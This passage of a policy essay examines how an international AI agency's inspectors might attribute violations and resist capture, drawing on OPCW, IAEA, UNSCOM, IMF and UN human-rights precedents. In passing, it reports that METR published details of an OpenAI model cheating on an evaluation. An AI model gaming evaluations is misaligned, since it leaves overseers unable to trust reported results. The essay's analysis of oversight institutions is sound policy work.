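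The votes that followed show how contested the new power was. McLeish gives the 2018 figures in *Chemical weapons*, and Asharq Al-Awsat gives those for 2021.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference, June 2018: let staff identify attackers | 82 | 24 | 26 | Passed |
| Council, October 2018: budget that paid for this | 27 | 5 | 8 | Failed, one vote short |
| Conference, November 2018: same budget | 99 | 27 | 18 | Passed |
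| Conference, November 2018: Chinese and Russian proposal to review the new power | 30 | 82 | 31 | Failed |
| Conference, April 2021: suspend Syria's rights | 87 | 15 | 34 | Passed |

Decisions in the Conference need two-thirds of the votes cast for or against. In June 2018 supporters won comfortably, with 82 of 106 votes, or 77 per cent. If abstentions had counted, they would have needed 88 votes and lost. The 82 were also well under half of the organisation's 193 members, and the 24 opponents included India and South Africa, so the dispute was not only between Russia and the West. The Council requires 28 votes in favour regardless of how many members vote, so a proposal there failed despite a vote of 27 to 5 in favour.

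Russia argued that only the Security Council may take coercive measures against states, and that deciding who is responsible is an important part of taking them. Iran said the Convention did not task the Director-General or the staff with attributing responsibility. Syria called the decision politicised and complained that its sponsors had used threats to pass it. By the end of the year, opponents were arguing that this new power required an amendment to the Convention, while supporters thought the existing text already covered it.

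Russia's argument is weaker. Naming an attacker does not coerce anybody, even if coercion may follow. Russia had also just closed the Security Council's own investigation, and if only the Council could attribute an attack, any permanent member could protect an ally from blame indefinitely.

Iran's argument deserves more respect. The Convention's annex on verification already required inspectors to report any information they came across that might identify the origin of a weapon. The June decision borrowed the annex's language about "origin", presumably to make the power look like an existing one. But reporting a clue found in a laboratory is a smaller task than running a permanent team to find out who ordered an attack. The Conference has broad authority to oversee the Convention and can give the staff additional functions, so the decision was probably lawful. It still imposed on the 24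 states that opposed it an arrangement they could fairly say they had not agreed to.

Alter's distinction does not fit this case exactly, because the "others" in her account are mainly private actors and officials. But the 82 governments were mostly creating an authority over other states. Syria had no say in whether paragraph 10 applied to it, while a country that is attacked on its own territory chooses whether to invite the investigators. Supporters accepted some risk, since a victim could invite the staff to name one of them, but for most of them that risk must have seemed remote.

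Syria's original consent to the Chemical Weapons Convention was not very free. It joined in 2013 under international pressure, after a nerve agent attack killed hundreds in Ghouta, a rebel-held area outside Damascus. A government that joins an AI treaty to avoid sanctions or an airstrike could later argue that it did not consent freely either.

### What the investigators found and what members did about it

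The OPCW's Secretariat set up an Investigation and Identification Team, which began work in June 2019. In the team's fifth report, the OPCW (2026) describes the limits of the team's authority. The team establishes facts but cannot make "final findings of non-compliance", and it leaves any legal conclusion to the member states and the courts. It applies a standard of "reasonable grounds", which is common among international fact-finding bodies but much lower than the standard a criminal court requires. It can't compel anyone to hand over evidence.

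For chemical weapons, this separation of fact from law leaves governments with very little to decide. The Convention bans all use, so once the team concludes that an air force helicopter dropped chlorine on a town, it is clear that the state was in breach. An AI agency's staff, by contrast, could find that a company exceeded a compute limit, and the council would still have to decide whether the company's government was in breach.

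The first report, published in April 2020, covered three attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. The team concluded that Syrian warplanes had dropped sarin on 24 and 30 March, and that a helicopter had dropped a cylinder of chlorine through the roof of a hospital on 25 March. The three attacks affected at least 106 people, according to extracts published by Al-Bab (2020). In later reports, the team attributed attacks at Saraqib, Douma and Kafr Zeita to the Syrian air force, and in the fourth it blamed Islamic State for one at Marea. Syria rejected the findings and dismissed the Saraqib report as "fabricated", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syria Rejects OPCW Report It Used Chemical Weapons in 2018*.

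Governments then decided how to respond. In July 2020, three months after the first report, the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities and munitions behind the Ltamenah attacks, disclose its remaining chemical weapons and correct its 2013 declaration. Abdulghany notes in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* that Syria did none of this. In April 2021 the Conference suspended Syria's rights to vote, stand for the Council and hold office in the organisation. Newsday reports that no member had been penalised this way before. Syria could still attend meetings and circulate documents, and it remained bound by every obligation in the Convention.

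The staff's conclusion led to a penalty about a year later, but only through two separate votes. The penalty achieved little while Bashar al-Assad was in power, as his government never cooperated with the team. After he fled in December 2024, the new authorities gave investigators full access to the country for the first time, for the Kafr Zeita report. By May 2026, they had handed over more than 50,000 pages of documents from the old chemical weapons programme. On 15 June 2026, Syria amended its declaration to add facilities, materials and munitions that Assad's government had left out, which supports what the Secretariat had been saying for years about the original. The new government has its own reasons for exposing the old one, but it is very unlikely to have invented the munitions.

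Lifting the penalty was more political than imposing it. The Conference had said Syria would regain its rights once the Director-General reported that it had completed every measure the Council had asked for. But members didn't want to punish a cooperative government for its predecessor's crimes, so they bypassed this technical test. In the OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025), the Conference let the Council decide instead and said this set no precedent. In June 2026, 19 of the 26 issues that the staff had raised about Syria's declaration were still open. On 9 July, the Council restored Syria's rights by consensus, on a proposal from Qatar that 66 other states had co-sponsored.

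That was probably the right decision, but the staff could not have made it, because nobody had asked them to weigh a change of government against an incomplete declaration. An AI treaty that required the staff to certify compliance before a penalty could be lifted would also need a way for governments to lift it early. But governments should have to say openly that they are overriding an unmet condition, as the OPCW's members more or less did, so that they are not tempted to pressure the staff to certify something untrue.

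### The dispute over Douma

On 7 April 2018 dozens of people died in Douma, a rebel-held town near Damascus, in what their neighbours said was a chlorine attack. The United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian targets a week later, before the OPCW had finished investigating, so the investigators knew their findings would make those three governments look either justified or reckless.

The Fact-Finding Mission's final report of March 2019 found reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon. Two inspectors disagreed. Ian Henderson had studied two gas cylinders found at the scene and thought they had more likely been placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft. His paper appeared online that May. Brendan Whelan, a chemist who had written most of an early draft, took his complaints to an outside panel in October, and WikiLeaks published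 internal documents.

Whelan (2026) says the final report left out the opinion of German military toxicologists who had ruled out chlorine as the cause of more than 40 deaths, as well as evidence that certain chlorinated chemicals were present only at natural levels. He says he wrote to the Director-General, Fernando Arias, to ask for a meeting. Arias's chief of cabinet told two colleagues that the instructions were "to not engage with this person", according to an email that the OPCW later submitted to a tribunal. The chief of cabinet had been France's representative to the OPCW at the time of the airstrikes, which Whelan considers a conflict of interest.

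The organisation answered that the dissenters had only part of the evidence. Arias told member states in February 2020 that the two men were not whistleblowers but people "who could not accept that their views were not backed by evidence". According to Al-Bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal’s ruling proves them* (2026), a blog post strongly critical of both men, Whelan never went to Douma itself and had left the OPCW six months before the final report. The OPCW says that he and his colleagues agreed in writing to the 2018 interim report. It told Henderson to pass his paper to the new identification team, because the Fact-Finding Mission's mandate did not cover who had put the cylinders there.

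That team published its own report on Douma in January 2023. It concluded that at least one helicopter of the Tiger Forces, an elite Syrian unit, had dropped two cylinders of chlorine on apartment buildings, killing 43 named individuals (OPCW 2023). Syria had not answered the team's requests for information, according to the UN record of a Security Council briefing. The investigators still examined the theory that rebels had staged the attack, and ruled it out for lack of evidence. They also consulted a toxicologist, who found the victims' symptoms broadly consistent with chlorine. Transcend Media Service's *‘Highly Protected’*, which takes Whelan's side, complains that the OPCW has never rebutted the earlier German opinion or explained why it left it out.

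The evidence for a chlorine attack is much stronger than the evidence that it was staged. A second team with more material reached the same conclusion as the first, and the dissenters' best documents raise doubts about particular points without showing what else could have happened. But the OPCW handled the disagreement badly. If the final report had included the German opinion and explained why the investigators did not accept it, readers could have weighed the two. Instead the opinion was leaked, and attention turned to its omission from the report.

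The inquiry into the leaks had a similar weakness. iNFOnews reported that Arias called it independent and external. But Melono (2020), in *Opening Remarks by the OPCW Deputy Director-General*, told member states that Arias had appointed her, his own deputy, to lead it with help from two outside investigators. The inquiry found that both men had broken confidentiality rules, and Arias barred Whelan from future employment. Whelan appealed to the tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears staff disputes at many international bodies. In late 2025 the tribunal ruled that the OPCW had denied him due process and awarded him €20,000 of the €350,000 he had asked for. The judges did not consider what happened in Douma, although his supporters announced in April and May 2026 that he had been proved right about it.

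An AI secretariat should expect the same thing to happen to it, and sooner. AI test results depend so much on the testers' choices that honest dissent will be common. The accused company will have better-paid scientists than the agency and a strong incentive to find the dissenter. Governments will also try to obtain the agency's documents. In April 2018, Dutch intelligence officers caught Russian agents preparing to hack the OPCW's wireless network from nearby.

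### When governments treat like cases unlike

None of this proves that councils of governments are more legitimate than expert staff. Fairness requires a judge to treat similar cases similarly, and the IAEA's Board has sometimes failed to do so.

In August 2004 South Korea told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that its scientists had carried out secret nuclear experiments. In 2000, a team at a state institute had used lasers to enrich about 200 milligrams of uranium, some of it to 77 per cent, which is close to weapons grade. In the early 1980s, other scientists had separated about 0.7 grams of plutonium. South Korea should have declared all of this. That November the IAEA's Board of Governors called the failures a matter of serious concern, noted that the quantities were small and that the experiments had stopped, and closed the discussion with a statement by its chairman. The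 board did not hold a vote, find South Korea in non-compliance or report it to the Security Council.

Iran's officials regularly cite this as proof of a double standard, but the comparison is less damaging than they suggest. Iran had hidden a programme for 18 years and was building an industrial enrichment plant. The Koreans had made less than 1/11,000 of the roughly 8 kilograms of plutonium that the IAEA assumes a first bomb takes. When the governors closed the Korean case, they had not yet found Iran in non-compliance either. They did so only in September 2005.

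The Board had treated a similar case in Romania as non-compliance. In 1992 Romania's new government revealed that scientists under the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu had secretly separated about 100 milligrams of plutonium in 1985. The Board reported this to the Security Council for information, without asking for any penalty. Like South Korea, Romania had come forward voluntarily about an experiment that had ended, and it had made only a seventh as much plutonium. If Romania's case was non-compliance, so was South Korea's. The most likely reason for the difference is that Romania's new leaders were happy to see the old regime condemned, while South Korea was embarrassed and had powerful friends on the Board.

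Pierre Goldschmidt, the IAEA's head of safeguards at the time, thinks the agency set a bad precedent. He believes the staff should explicitly report non-compliance whenever the facts support it, without considering how governments will react, and then let the Board decide what to do. His criticism also applies to the secretariat, because the Director General's report on South Korea described failures to report but avoided the word "non-compliance". Staff who expect a council to be lenient may soften their conclusions.

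John Carlson, then head of Australia's safeguards office, was more willing to leave room for judgement. In *Defining Noncompliance* (2009), he pointed out that the IAEA's rules do not define noncompliance. States make many mistakes in their nuclear accounts, and a system that sent every late form to the Security Council would soon collapse. He thought the Board should decide which failures are serious.

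In *The Problem with Nuclear Mind Reading* (2009), James Acton, a physicist who works on nuclear policy, warned against the practice of making compliance depend on whether a state intended to build a weapon. Inspectors can establish what a state did, but its intentions are nearly always arguable, and governments will interpret them according to whom they trust. South Korea and Iran look very different if the test is intention, but more alike if the test is whether they hid nuclear material they had to declare.

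Acton's point can settle part of the disagreement between the other two. The staff can apply a rule to every country in the same way if it concerns conduct and the treaty lists which failures are serious, which leaves the council little discretion over the finding. If the rule concerns intention, or the treaty doesn't specify which failures are serious, the staff would be making the same political judgements as the governors with less authority to make them. An AI treaty could state, for example, that concealing any run above the limit is non-compliance whatever its purpose, while an error of under 10 per cent in a declared run is not. Two countries that hid identical runs would then get the same finding, and governments could still be as lenient as they liked about the consequences.

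### What the public will accept from an international body

All these arguments concern whether a body deserves authority. Political scientists have also tested whether people in fact grant it, using survey experiments in which they show randomly chosen groups different information and compare the answers.

Lisa Dellmuth and Jonas Tallberg surveyed nearly 10,000 people in Germany, Britain and the United States for *Elite Communication and the Popular Legitimacy of International Organizations* (2021). Respondents read praise or criticism of one of five organisations, including the United Nations and the International Monetary Fund, from a national government, a civil society group or the organisation itself. Criticism moved opinion more than praise did, and governments and civil society groups had more influence than the organisations speaking for themselves. It made no difference whether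 the speaker talked about fair procedures or good results.

If a secretariat's staff alone accused a country of breaking an AI treaty, they would have to defend their finding to that country's public against its own government. The government would be the more persuasive messenger and would have the more persuasive kind of message. The staff would do better if other governments and independent scientists publicly supported the finding. A council vote gives governments a reason to do so, since they would be defending their own decision.

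In an earlier experiment, *Institutional Sources of Legitimacy for International Organisations* (2019), Dellmuth, Tallberg and Jan Aart Scholte varied the qualities of the organisation. In four countries on different continents, people cared about both how a body took decisions and what it achieved, and they valued expertise as well as democracy and fairness. Fewer of these qualities mattered for security bodies than for economic ones. The public therefore doesn't seem hostile to experts in general. But neither experiment tested how people respond when a body has just found their own country guilty, the case where their view would matter most and support for the body would probably be lowest.

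### Which safeguards answer which objection

A right of reply addresses the complaint that the staff are unfair. The agency could send the accused state its draft conclusion, allow ten days for an answer and publish the answer with the report. It should not wait for a state that stays silent, as Syria did, because states could then stop a case by not answering. The investigators in Syria were right to examine the staging theory without help from its supporters. A right of reply would not satisfy a state that denies the staff's authority to investigate it, and such a state may refuse to answer for fear of seeming to accept that authority.

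Published evidence lets outsiders check the reasoning, which Buchanan and Keohane regard as essential. The OPCW had good reason to design its investigations to keep witnesses and consultants anonymous, since some of them could have been killed, but this meant the public had to rely mostly on trust. An AI agency would have fewer witnesses to protect, so it could explain its reasoning more fully even if it had to withhold test questions and trade secrets.

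Douma is the best argument for including signed dissents in the final report, which should also have to answer them point by point. Dissenters would have no veto and no right to leak. This would not have satisfied people determined to believe the attack was staged, but they could not have pointed to a suppressed document. It could also help the staff, because inspectors who can record their dissent in the report have less reason to go to WikiLeaks.

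Of these safeguards, only independent review works against a secretariat acting in bad faith. The reviewers must not report to the Director-General, which rules out an inquiry led by the Director-General's deputy. They must also work quickly. Whelan waited about six years for a ruling on his own treatment. A standing scientific panel with access to the evidence could review technical conclusions and give the council its opinion alongside the staff's.

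Scientists can't say whether the staff exceeded their legal powers, so a court would have to judge that objection. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows the Conference or the Council, with the UN General Assembly's permission, to ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion. Members never obtained one on the June 2018 decision. An opinion would probably not have changed Russia's mind, but it might have reassured some of the 26 governments that abstained.

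Such safeguards cannot replace a state's consent. To secure that consent, the drafters would have to write the staff's power to name violators into the treaty from the start and specify who can extend it. They could require a formal amendment that binds only the states that ratify it, which would respect sovereignty but allow any country to stay outside a new power aimed at it. Or they could let two-thirds of the members extend the power for everyone, as the OPCW did, and state this rule plainly before anyone signs. Under the second rule, a government named by the staff could still dispute the evidence, but it could not claim that it had never agreed to the procedure.

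## Capture of the staff by developers and governments

A state that has agreed to let an agency's experts judge it can still object if someone else has influenced them. A developer can capture inspectors without bribing them, because they may hope for a job at the company they inspect, may have trained there, or may depend on it for access. A government can put pressure on inspectors or place its own people among them. It is much harder to prove that any of this influenced a finding than to show that it could have, because a biased inspector and an honest one who made a mistake can write the same report.

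### Hiring from the companies under inspection

Inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, while senior engineers working on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. They give no source for these figures, which are probably best read as rough estimates. By these estimates, the lowest-paid of these engineers would earn almost four times as much as the best-paid inspector. The best-paid inspector would earn $910,000 in seven years, and an engineer on $3 million would earn that in less than four months.

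The OPCW also limits service to seven years, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues blame the limit for a brain drain. Even if all of its roughly 100 inspectors stayed for the full term, the organisation would have to replace about 14 a year. A limit on service can protect against capture, since nobody stays long enough to become too comfortable with the people they oversee. But it also means every inspector will need another employer. Arms control agencies have mostly recruited from fields with few private-sector jobs, whereas many of the best-paid jobs open to AI inspectors would be at the companies they had just inspected.

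Even a small risk of losing such a job could matter to an inspector. Suppose that an inspector on $130,000 hopes to spend five years at a developer on $500,000, and fears that a harsh report would cut the chance of an offer by 10 percentage points. If the alternative is another job at $130,000, the expected loss is

0.1 × 5 × ($500,000 − $130,000) = $185,000,

which is well over a year's salary.

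Research on finance suggests that the hope of a job can affect judgment, though not always in the company's favour. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) found that analysts at credit rating agencies gave inflated ratings to companies that later hired them. But *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) found that lawyers who left the American securities regulator for firms defending clients against it had generally been tougher enforcers, perhaps because toughness showed off their skill. An AI inspector hoping to join a developer looks more like the rating analyst, although some developers would surely want to hire someone good at finding faults in models.

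People already move from developers to the bodies that test their models. In April 2024 the US Commerce Department made Paul Christiano, who had led research at OpenAI on aligning language models, head of AI safety at its new AI Safety Institute. The British institute hired Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind, and METR's founder, Beth Barnes, had worked at OpenAI. These moves create an opportunity for influence and show how few people outside the industry can do this work, but they are not evidence that anyone softened a finding. Christiano had left OpenAI three years earlier and was well known for warning about the dangers of AI, and METR has published unflattering details of how OpenAI's model cheated.

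In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice and said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity. An inspector who had signed such a promise, or who still owned part of a former employer, would have a financial reason to treat that company leniently. The agency would have to check for both before hiring anyone.

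### Access on the developer's terms

An agency that hired nobody from the industry would still need developers to give it access to their models. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a July 2026 article by three former officials and policy specialists, points out that companies grant evaluators access at their own discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement and for one release at a time. An evaluator who embarrasses a company over one model may therefore have to ask the same company for access to the next. OpenAI's right to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol gave the company a similar opportunity to influence an evaluator, although METR says its conclusions did not change.

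Payment could create a similar dependence. METR has said it takes no money from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free model access and computing credits. The Council on Foreign Relations article compares companies that fund their own evaluators to those that paid agencies to rate their bonds before the 2008 financial crisis, an arrangement that undermined public trust.

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Embedded evaluators would probably see far more than visitors do and might notice a dangerous training run in time to stop it, but they would also work every day alongside the people they were judging.

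Before the financial crisis, American bank supervisors stationed examiners at the largest banks. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to find out why it had missed the danger. ProPublica reported in 2014 that his interviewees described supervisors who deferred to the banks, and that one claimed to have seen capture set in within three weeks of starting the job. Embedded AI evaluators would be better able to resist capture if the company could not remove them and they could publish without its approval.

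### The inspectors that governments lent to the United Nations

Governments can influence a staff by supplying its members. In April 1991, after the Gulf War, the Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. According to the plan for the commission's successor (United Nations, 2000), UNSCOM relied mainly on staff whom national governments had lent and still paid. This gave it people who could recognise a weapons programme, and they did the job well. By 1995 they had evidence of a biological weapons programme that Iraq had denied having, according to the Washington Institute, an American research organisation.

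In January 1999, American newspapers reported that the United States had used UNSCOM to spy on Saddam Hussein's security services. The Clinton administration confirmed that it had installed equipment in Iraq, at UNSCOM's request, to intercept the services' coded radio messages. According to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, the administration gave UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, and his American deputy the parts of the intercepts relevant to disarmament and kept the rest. The newspapers reported that this information had helped Washington choose targets for air strikes in December 1998. American officials replied that Iraq was to blame, because the same units guarded both the forbidden weapons and the regime.

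In March, the Washington Post described a separate operation, which it said UNSCOM had known nothing about. UNSCOM's remote monitoring system, which used video cameras, grew to cover more than 300 Iraqi sites. Gellman, the Post's reporter, writes that inspectors drove out to collect the tapes for the first three years. In 1996 UNSCOM installed equipment to transmit the pictures to Baghdad. According to Springer's summary of the Post's article in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, American technicians hid antennas in this equipment to intercept microwave messages between Iraqi commanders and their units. Those messages were unrelated to UNSCOM's task.

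The White House would not say whether it had hidden the operation from UNSCOM. Butler, his predecessor Rolf Ekeus and the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, denied knowing of it. A former inspector, Scott Ritter, claimed that a team with nine CIA officials was in Iraq during a coup attempt in June 1996 and might have organised it. CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* cites the New York Times as saying that he did not prove all his claims.

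The evidence ranges from an official admission to an unproven allegation. The United States used the inspectors' access for its own purposes, which did UNSCOM great harm, but none of the evidence shows that it dictated what UNSCOM concluded about Iraq's weapons. Iraq had stopped the inspections in 1998, before the newspaper reports, but the reports gave it a much better argument against letting the same inspectors back in. Britain's Iraq Inquiry, in *Development of UK strategy and options, September to November 2002*, attributes the decision to replace UNSCOM to allegations that it had not been impartial and that Western intelligence agencies had used it.

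The Security Council created the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC) in December 1999, with staffing rules meant to prevent a repetition.

| | UNSCOM | UNMOVIC |
|---|---|---|
| Who employed the staff | Mainly the governments that lent them | Mainly the UN, under a rule against taking instructions from any government |
| Experts paid by governments | The usual arrangement | Only in special circumstances, with the chairman's express approval |
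| Intelligence | The United States kept part of what it intercepted while helping UNSCOM | Governments could supply it but got none back; only the chairman and one office could receive it |
| Security Council's role | Set broad policy and left UNSCOM to carry it out | Closer control, with a report every three months |

The change deprived UNMOVIC of a good deal of experience. By April 2000 about two-thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had left, and those still on government contracts had to compete with outsiders for the new jobs. When inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002, the Christian Science Monitor ran an article titled *Inexperience marks team of inspectors*. The newspaper also reported doubts that a UN salary would protect inspectors from pressure by their home countries.

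Some inspectors have apparently resisted government pressure. A former IAEA inspector writes in SIPRI's *Twenty years ago in Iraq, ignoring the expert weapons inspectors* that Washington and London ignored much of what UN-mandated inspectors learned in the four months before the 2003 invasion. Those inspectors included American nuclear experts, so nationality does not determine what an inspector will report.

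An AI agency would be tempted to borrow staff for the same reason as UNSCOM, and its inspectors would see secrets of great commercial as well as military value. The Council on Foreign Relations article warns that a body with early access to every leading laboratory's models would become one of the world's most valuable espionage targets. Adopting UNMOVIC's one-way rule would at least forbid the agency to pass those secrets on. The draft treaty by MIRI's team instead requires the technical body to give Washington and Beijing everything it receives. This is less deceptive than a hidden antenna, but it would give a third country good reason to keep the inspectors out.

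### How the IMF's staff missed the financial crisis

The staff of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) overlooked the dangers that led to the financial crisis of 2007–08, without anyone having infiltrated the organization. The IMF monitors its members' economies so that it can warn them of risks. *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011), by the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, examines how well it did this from 2004 to 2007. The office is independent of the IMF's management and works at arm's length from its Executive Board, which represents the member governments. After studying internal documents and interviewing staff and officials, the office concluded that the IMF had given few clear warnings.

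IMF staff had praised the light regulation of banks in the United States and Britain and recommended it to other rich countries. They told Germany and Canada that their banks were less profitable than others and urged reforms to remove obstacles. Some of those obstacles later helped protect the two countries from the crisis. Iceland's banking sector grew from about the size of the country's annual output in 2003 to almost ten times that, yet in 2007 the staff called Iceland's medium-term prospects "enviable".

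The evaluators did not think missing data was a core reason. Staff had ignored or misread available figures on credit growth and household debt, and in April 2008, without access to any more data, they estimated that losses could reach $1 trillion. The evaluators put more weight on groupthink, the tendency of a close-knit group not to question its basic assumptions. Most of the staff were macroeconomists who believed that markets would discipline themselves and that advanced economies were unlikely to have a major crisis. Raghuram Rajan, the IMF's own chief economist, warned in August 2005 that a loss of confidence could stop banks from lending to one another, but his colleagues did not follow up.

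The report also describes "perhaps a case of intellectual capture", in which the staff deferred to governments and central banks. American and British officials had many highly qualified economists and better data on their own banks, and IMF staff were sometimes in awe of them. Staff and managers reported no overt American pressure to change their conclusions, though some other large countries insisted on softer wording. The evaluators found that political constraints were not a major factor, except possibly for self-censorship. One staff member explained the staff's caution by saying "you're owned by these governments", and several senior staff thought strong dissent could ruin a career.

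Self-censorship may also explain why the IMF screened only emerging economies for signs of a coming crisis. Some senior staff said it would have been uncomfortable to tell advanced countries that they were on the list. In 2009, staff applied a new version of the screening to data available in 2006, and it identified the United States, Britain and Iceland as high risk. They had designed that version after the crisis, so the result probably overstates how well the method would have worked at the time.

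The evaluators also had the benefit of hindsight, as they acknowledge, and many economists outside the IMF made the same mistakes. But an AI agency could easily make the same kind of mistake. Its staff would question developers who knew more about the models and had often studied in the same departments and read the same papers. If most of the field wrongly believed that a safeguard worked, an inspector with no shares, no job offer and no government behind them would probably believe it too, so rules on conflicts of interest would not help.

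An institution's habits are also hard to change after a failure. The staff response (IMF 2011) listed reforms such as mandatory stability assessments for important financial centres, but the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's later twentieth-anniversary retrospective still mentions concerns about groupthink and poor communication between departments.

### Governments that champion their own companies

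Supporters of a strong secretariat can reply that governments are open to capture too. In November 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, Reuters reported that France, Germany and Italy had agreed to push for codes of conduct instead of binding rules for developers of general-purpose models. Two promising developers, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, had lobbied for lighter rules. The final law did include binding duties, but the three governments had taken a position that suited their own companies.

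Industry may also shape what a government thinks before it sends anyone to a council. On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body for AI modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the industry-funded body that oversees American brokers. Three days later, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal based on the same model. The timing doesn't prove that Hassabis influenced that proposal, and the idea may be a good one. Still, an American delegate to an AI agency could easily have learned about AI from the companies whose models were under discussion.

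Governments can also weaken a staff by interfering with recruitment. The Washington Institute reported that some members of the Security Council wanted to placate Iraq by keeping experienced arms control professionals off the staff of UNMOVIC, and that its chairman, Hans Blix, was resisting them.

Bias is easier to spot in a council, because everyone knows which country each delegate represents and which companies are based there, and rivals have a motive to point it out. Some members of the IMF's board questioned the staff's optimism. In spring 2005 one described conditions as "the calm before the storm", and another later compared Iceland to a hedge fund.

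Rivalry between member states protects against capture only when the rivals want different things. If the United States and China both wanted to shield their leading developers from a stricter compute limit, a council in which each had a veto could not impose one. Countries without an AI industry would have less to protect, but they might depend on the United States or China for trade or access to AI models.

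### What the remedies would cost in expertise

Higher pay is the only obvious remedy that would attract experts without driving others away. Paying 100 inspectors $500,000 each would cost $50 million a year, compared with $13 million at the top of today's range. This would remove the financial reason to please a developer for an inspector hoping to move to a $500,000 job. But an inspector hoping to earn $3 million would still lose an expected $1.25 million from the same 10-point drop in the chance of a five-year job. Higher pay would also not address shared assumptions, since people who came for the money could still share the industry's beliefs.

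Cooling-off periods, which bar inspectors from joining a developer for some time after they leave, would deprive the agency of much more expertise. An engineer's knowledge of AI could be badly out of date after a two-year ban, so many good candidates would never apply. The agency could keep paying inspectors during the ban, which would cost about $1.8 million a year for 14 leavers at $130,000 each, but it could not keep their skills current. A ban that covered only the companies an inspector had recently reported on would deter candidates less.

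The agency could also keep new recruits away from cases involving their former employers. That would exclude the people who know those companies' systems best, which is a serious loss when only a few developers are at the frontier. A reasonable compromise would let the recruits answer colleagues' questions in writing but take no part in reaching the conclusion.

Mixed teams would guard against groupthink better than a ban on hiring from developers. The IMF's evaluators wanted more staff with experience of financial markets, and an AI agency should similarly hire people who have worked for developers. It could put them on the same teams as academics, security specialists and people from rival countries. Reserving places by nationality or profession would probably mean turning down some stronger engineers, and people from different fields would need more time to understand one another.

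Diversity among reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose that each of five reviewers has a 20 per cent chance of missing a violation. If their errors are independent, a majority will miss it about 6 per cent of the time. If their errors all come from the same false assumption, all five will miss it 20 per cent of the time, the same rate as a single reviewer.

Outside replication, in which a separate team repeats the evaluation with its own methods, can reveal both bias and honest error. The agency could not have every evaluation repeated, because each specialist on the second team is one it cannot employ. Anyone the staff accuse will demand a second evaluation, but capture by a developer would more often produce a report that wrongly clears a model, and nobody at the company would complain about that. The agency should therefore also have evaluations repeated for a random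 sample of favourable reports and for every report that clears a model by a narrow margin. The second team would need its own right of access, since a developer could otherwise refuse to let it in.

The agency's staff would find it easier to publish bad news about developers if developers did not control their funding. The Council on Foreign Relations article recommends that only non-industry money pay for writing safety standards, though companies could help pay for shared testing equipment. An agency that gave up industry money without replacing it would have to hire fewer or cheaper experts. Government money has its own risks. UNESCO, the UN's cultural organisation, lost about 22 per cent of its budget when the United States stopped paying after members admitted Palestine in 2011.

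An AI agency might be funded the way UNMOVIC was. According to UNMOVIC's *Basic facts*, its money came from a small share of Iraq's oil revenue under a UN programme. Iraq in effect paid for the inspections but did not set the inspectors' budget. An AI treaty could charge developers a levy on their computing power, at a rate fixed for several years, and send the money straight to the agency. The companies would fund their inspectors but could not cut the inspectors' pay after an unwelcome report.

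## What happened when international bodies judged a great power

Even a well-paid staff with its own source of money might hesitate to accuse the United States or China. In each of the five cases below, all from the past twenty years, an international body had to judge the United States, China or Russia. Expert staff judged three of the cases, at the United Nations human rights office, the International Monetary Fund and the OPCW. Panels of trade specialists judged the case at the World Trade Organization, and a council of governments judged the one at the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO).

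### Xinjiang and the UN human rights office

From 2017, the UN received reports that China was detaining large numbers of Uyghurs and members of other mostly Muslim groups in Xinjiang, a region in its far west. The Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR), a secretariat, can assess a country's record without a vote by governments, but it can't enter the country without permission. According to *breaking down the UN's Xinjiang report*, an explainer by the Geneva campaign group ISHR, High Commissioner Michelle Bachelet asked for unrestricted access in September 2018. Three years later she had made no progress, and her staff were finalising an assessment from the information they had. She visited China in May 2022 but said the trip was not an investigation.

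OHCHR (2022) issued the assessment on 31 August 2022. Its staff based it on Chinese laws and official documents, satellite images and interviews with 40 people. They concluded that "serious human rights violations have been committed" (quoted in WorldECR's *OHCHR report gives weight to Xinjiang human rights concerns*, 2022). They also concluded that the detentions might amount to crimes against humanity, but left that legal verdict to others.

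Bachelet published the report almost four years after the request for access and nearly a year after she had said it was close to finished. She released it minutes before her term ended, according to DW's *UN Human Rights Council against opening debate on Xinjiang* (2022). In her last week in office, she told reporters that about 40 governments had signed a letter asking her not to publish it.

China rejected the assessment as disinformation in a long reply, which the office published alongside it. China then lobbied the Human Rights Council, a body of 47 governments, where Western states had proposed only a debate on the report, not a condemnation or an inquiry. On 6 October the motion failed by 19 votes to 17, with 11 abstentions, only the second defeat of a motion in the Council's 16 years, according to Axios' *UN Human Rights Council rejects debate on Xinjiang abuses* (2022). Shortly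 before the vote, China's ambassador warned that the motion would create a "dangerous shortcut" (The New Arab, 2022). Many developing countries apparently feared losing Chinese investment, according to RFE/RL's *West Rebuked In UN Rights Council Vote* (2022).

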